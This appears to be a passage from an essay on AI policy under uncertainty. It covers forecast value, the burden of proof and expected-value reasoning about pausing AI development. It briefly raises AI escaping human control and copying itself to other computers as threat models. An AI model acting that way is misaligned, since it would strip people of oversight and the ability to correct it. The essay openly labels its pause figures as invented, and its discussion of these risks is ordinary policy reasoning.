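The first part is the cost of being badly adapted to current conditions. The second is the cost of adjusting, and *α* sets how large it is. Each period, the decision-maker also receives new forecasts for all later periods, and the accuracy of these forecasts can vary with lead time.

The adjustment cost grows with the square of the change, so moving *X* by 10 units at once costs 50*α*, while moving it by one unit in each of ten periods costs only 5*α*. A long-range forecast can therefore save money by giving people time to adjust gradually. If adjusting is free, they can wait for the short-range forecast and lose nothing. Millner and Heyen found that accurate short-range forecasts can be much more important than accurate long-range ones even when adjustment costs and long-run uncertainty are large.

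Their result doesn't apply to decisions that people can make only once. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of a farmer, who can't change crops halfway through the season. Local governments adapting to climate change, however, can often revise their plans, so better short-range forecasts may help them more than models that reach further ahead.

In the model, every mistake can be reversed at a cost, which is true of some outcomes of AI but not others. A government can change its retraining programs every year as it learns which jobs AI is replacing. It can also wait for prices to fall before changing pensions, so it has little need to know exactly when abundance will arrive. But nobody can adjust after extinction, and a country may be unable to take back control from an AI that has escaped it. When a mistake might be permanent, people need a warning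 early enough to prevent it, even if the warning is imprecise.

### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. In their view, these people must justify their probability estimates and answer the worry that the estimates are too high, perhaps because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, since nobody is using low estimates to argue for restrictions. Thorstad similarly asks for strong evidence from people who predict explosive growth.

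Governments should have to justify coercion. But a company that releases a dangerous system also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. If the company relies on a claim that its system is safe, it needs evidence for that claim too.

Sandberg gives an example of reassurance that was badly wrong. In 1940, *Scientific American* published an article about nuclear chain reactions called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". French physicists had found that the reaction in a large mass of uranium under water died out. They cautioned that this might be true only of their experiment, but the article reported that most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. Engineers then deliberately changed the conditions, slowing the neutrons down to make reactors and using other materials to make bombs.

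Sandberg concludes that evidence of safety under known conditions is not enough if people can change the conditions. A test showing that today's AI can't copy itself to other computers is good evidence about today's AI, but much weaker evidence about a system with better tools and more training. However, one alarm that proved justified doesn't make other alarms credible, since some, such as Malthus's, proved unjustified.

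What people should believe and what they should do are separate questions. An extreme claim, hopeful or frightening, needs strong evidence before anyone should believe it. But people may have reason to act on a claim they think is probably false if acting takes few resources and waiting could be disastrous. For example, people buy fire insurance without proof that their house will burn down.

Either pausing AI development or continuing it could lead to deaths. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI would prevent five million deaths a year, and a one-year pause would delay this benefit by a year. The pause would then lead to 2.5 million deaths on average. If it also lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about eight million of the eight billion people now alive, again on average. If it lowered the chance by only 0.01 points, it would save about 800,000 and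 do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody can reliably measure the most important one, the effect of a pause on extinction risk. Supporters and opponents of a pause both need evidence for their estimate of that effect.

Very large stakes can't replace that evidence, because they can support either caution or haste, depending on which tiny probability someone chooses to mention. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* reproduces estimates of how many people might ever live, the largest of which is 10⁴⁵. If that many lives were at stake, a policy with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of saving them would save 10¹⁵ lives on average, more than 100,000 times the present population. But an opponent could claim that the policy has an equally tiny chance of destroying them. The essay also quotes a claim that a single second's delay loses ten billion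 lives, which seems to favor hurrying.

Popper worried about what people would accept for the sake of a promised future. He said in an interview that Marxism had appealed to him because it joined a prophecy to a moral demand. It held that socialism was bound to come, so good people had to help it along, and anyone who resisted shared the blame for the violence. A promise of abundance can put similar pressure on people if its supporters call it inevitable and ask others to give up their jobs or safety rules for it, and so can a warning of extinction if its supporters ask for emergency powers. Demands for irreversible actions should require the strongest evidence. Tracking the price of household robots requires almost no evidence that abundance is coming, but abolishing pensions because money will soon be meaningless would require a great deal.
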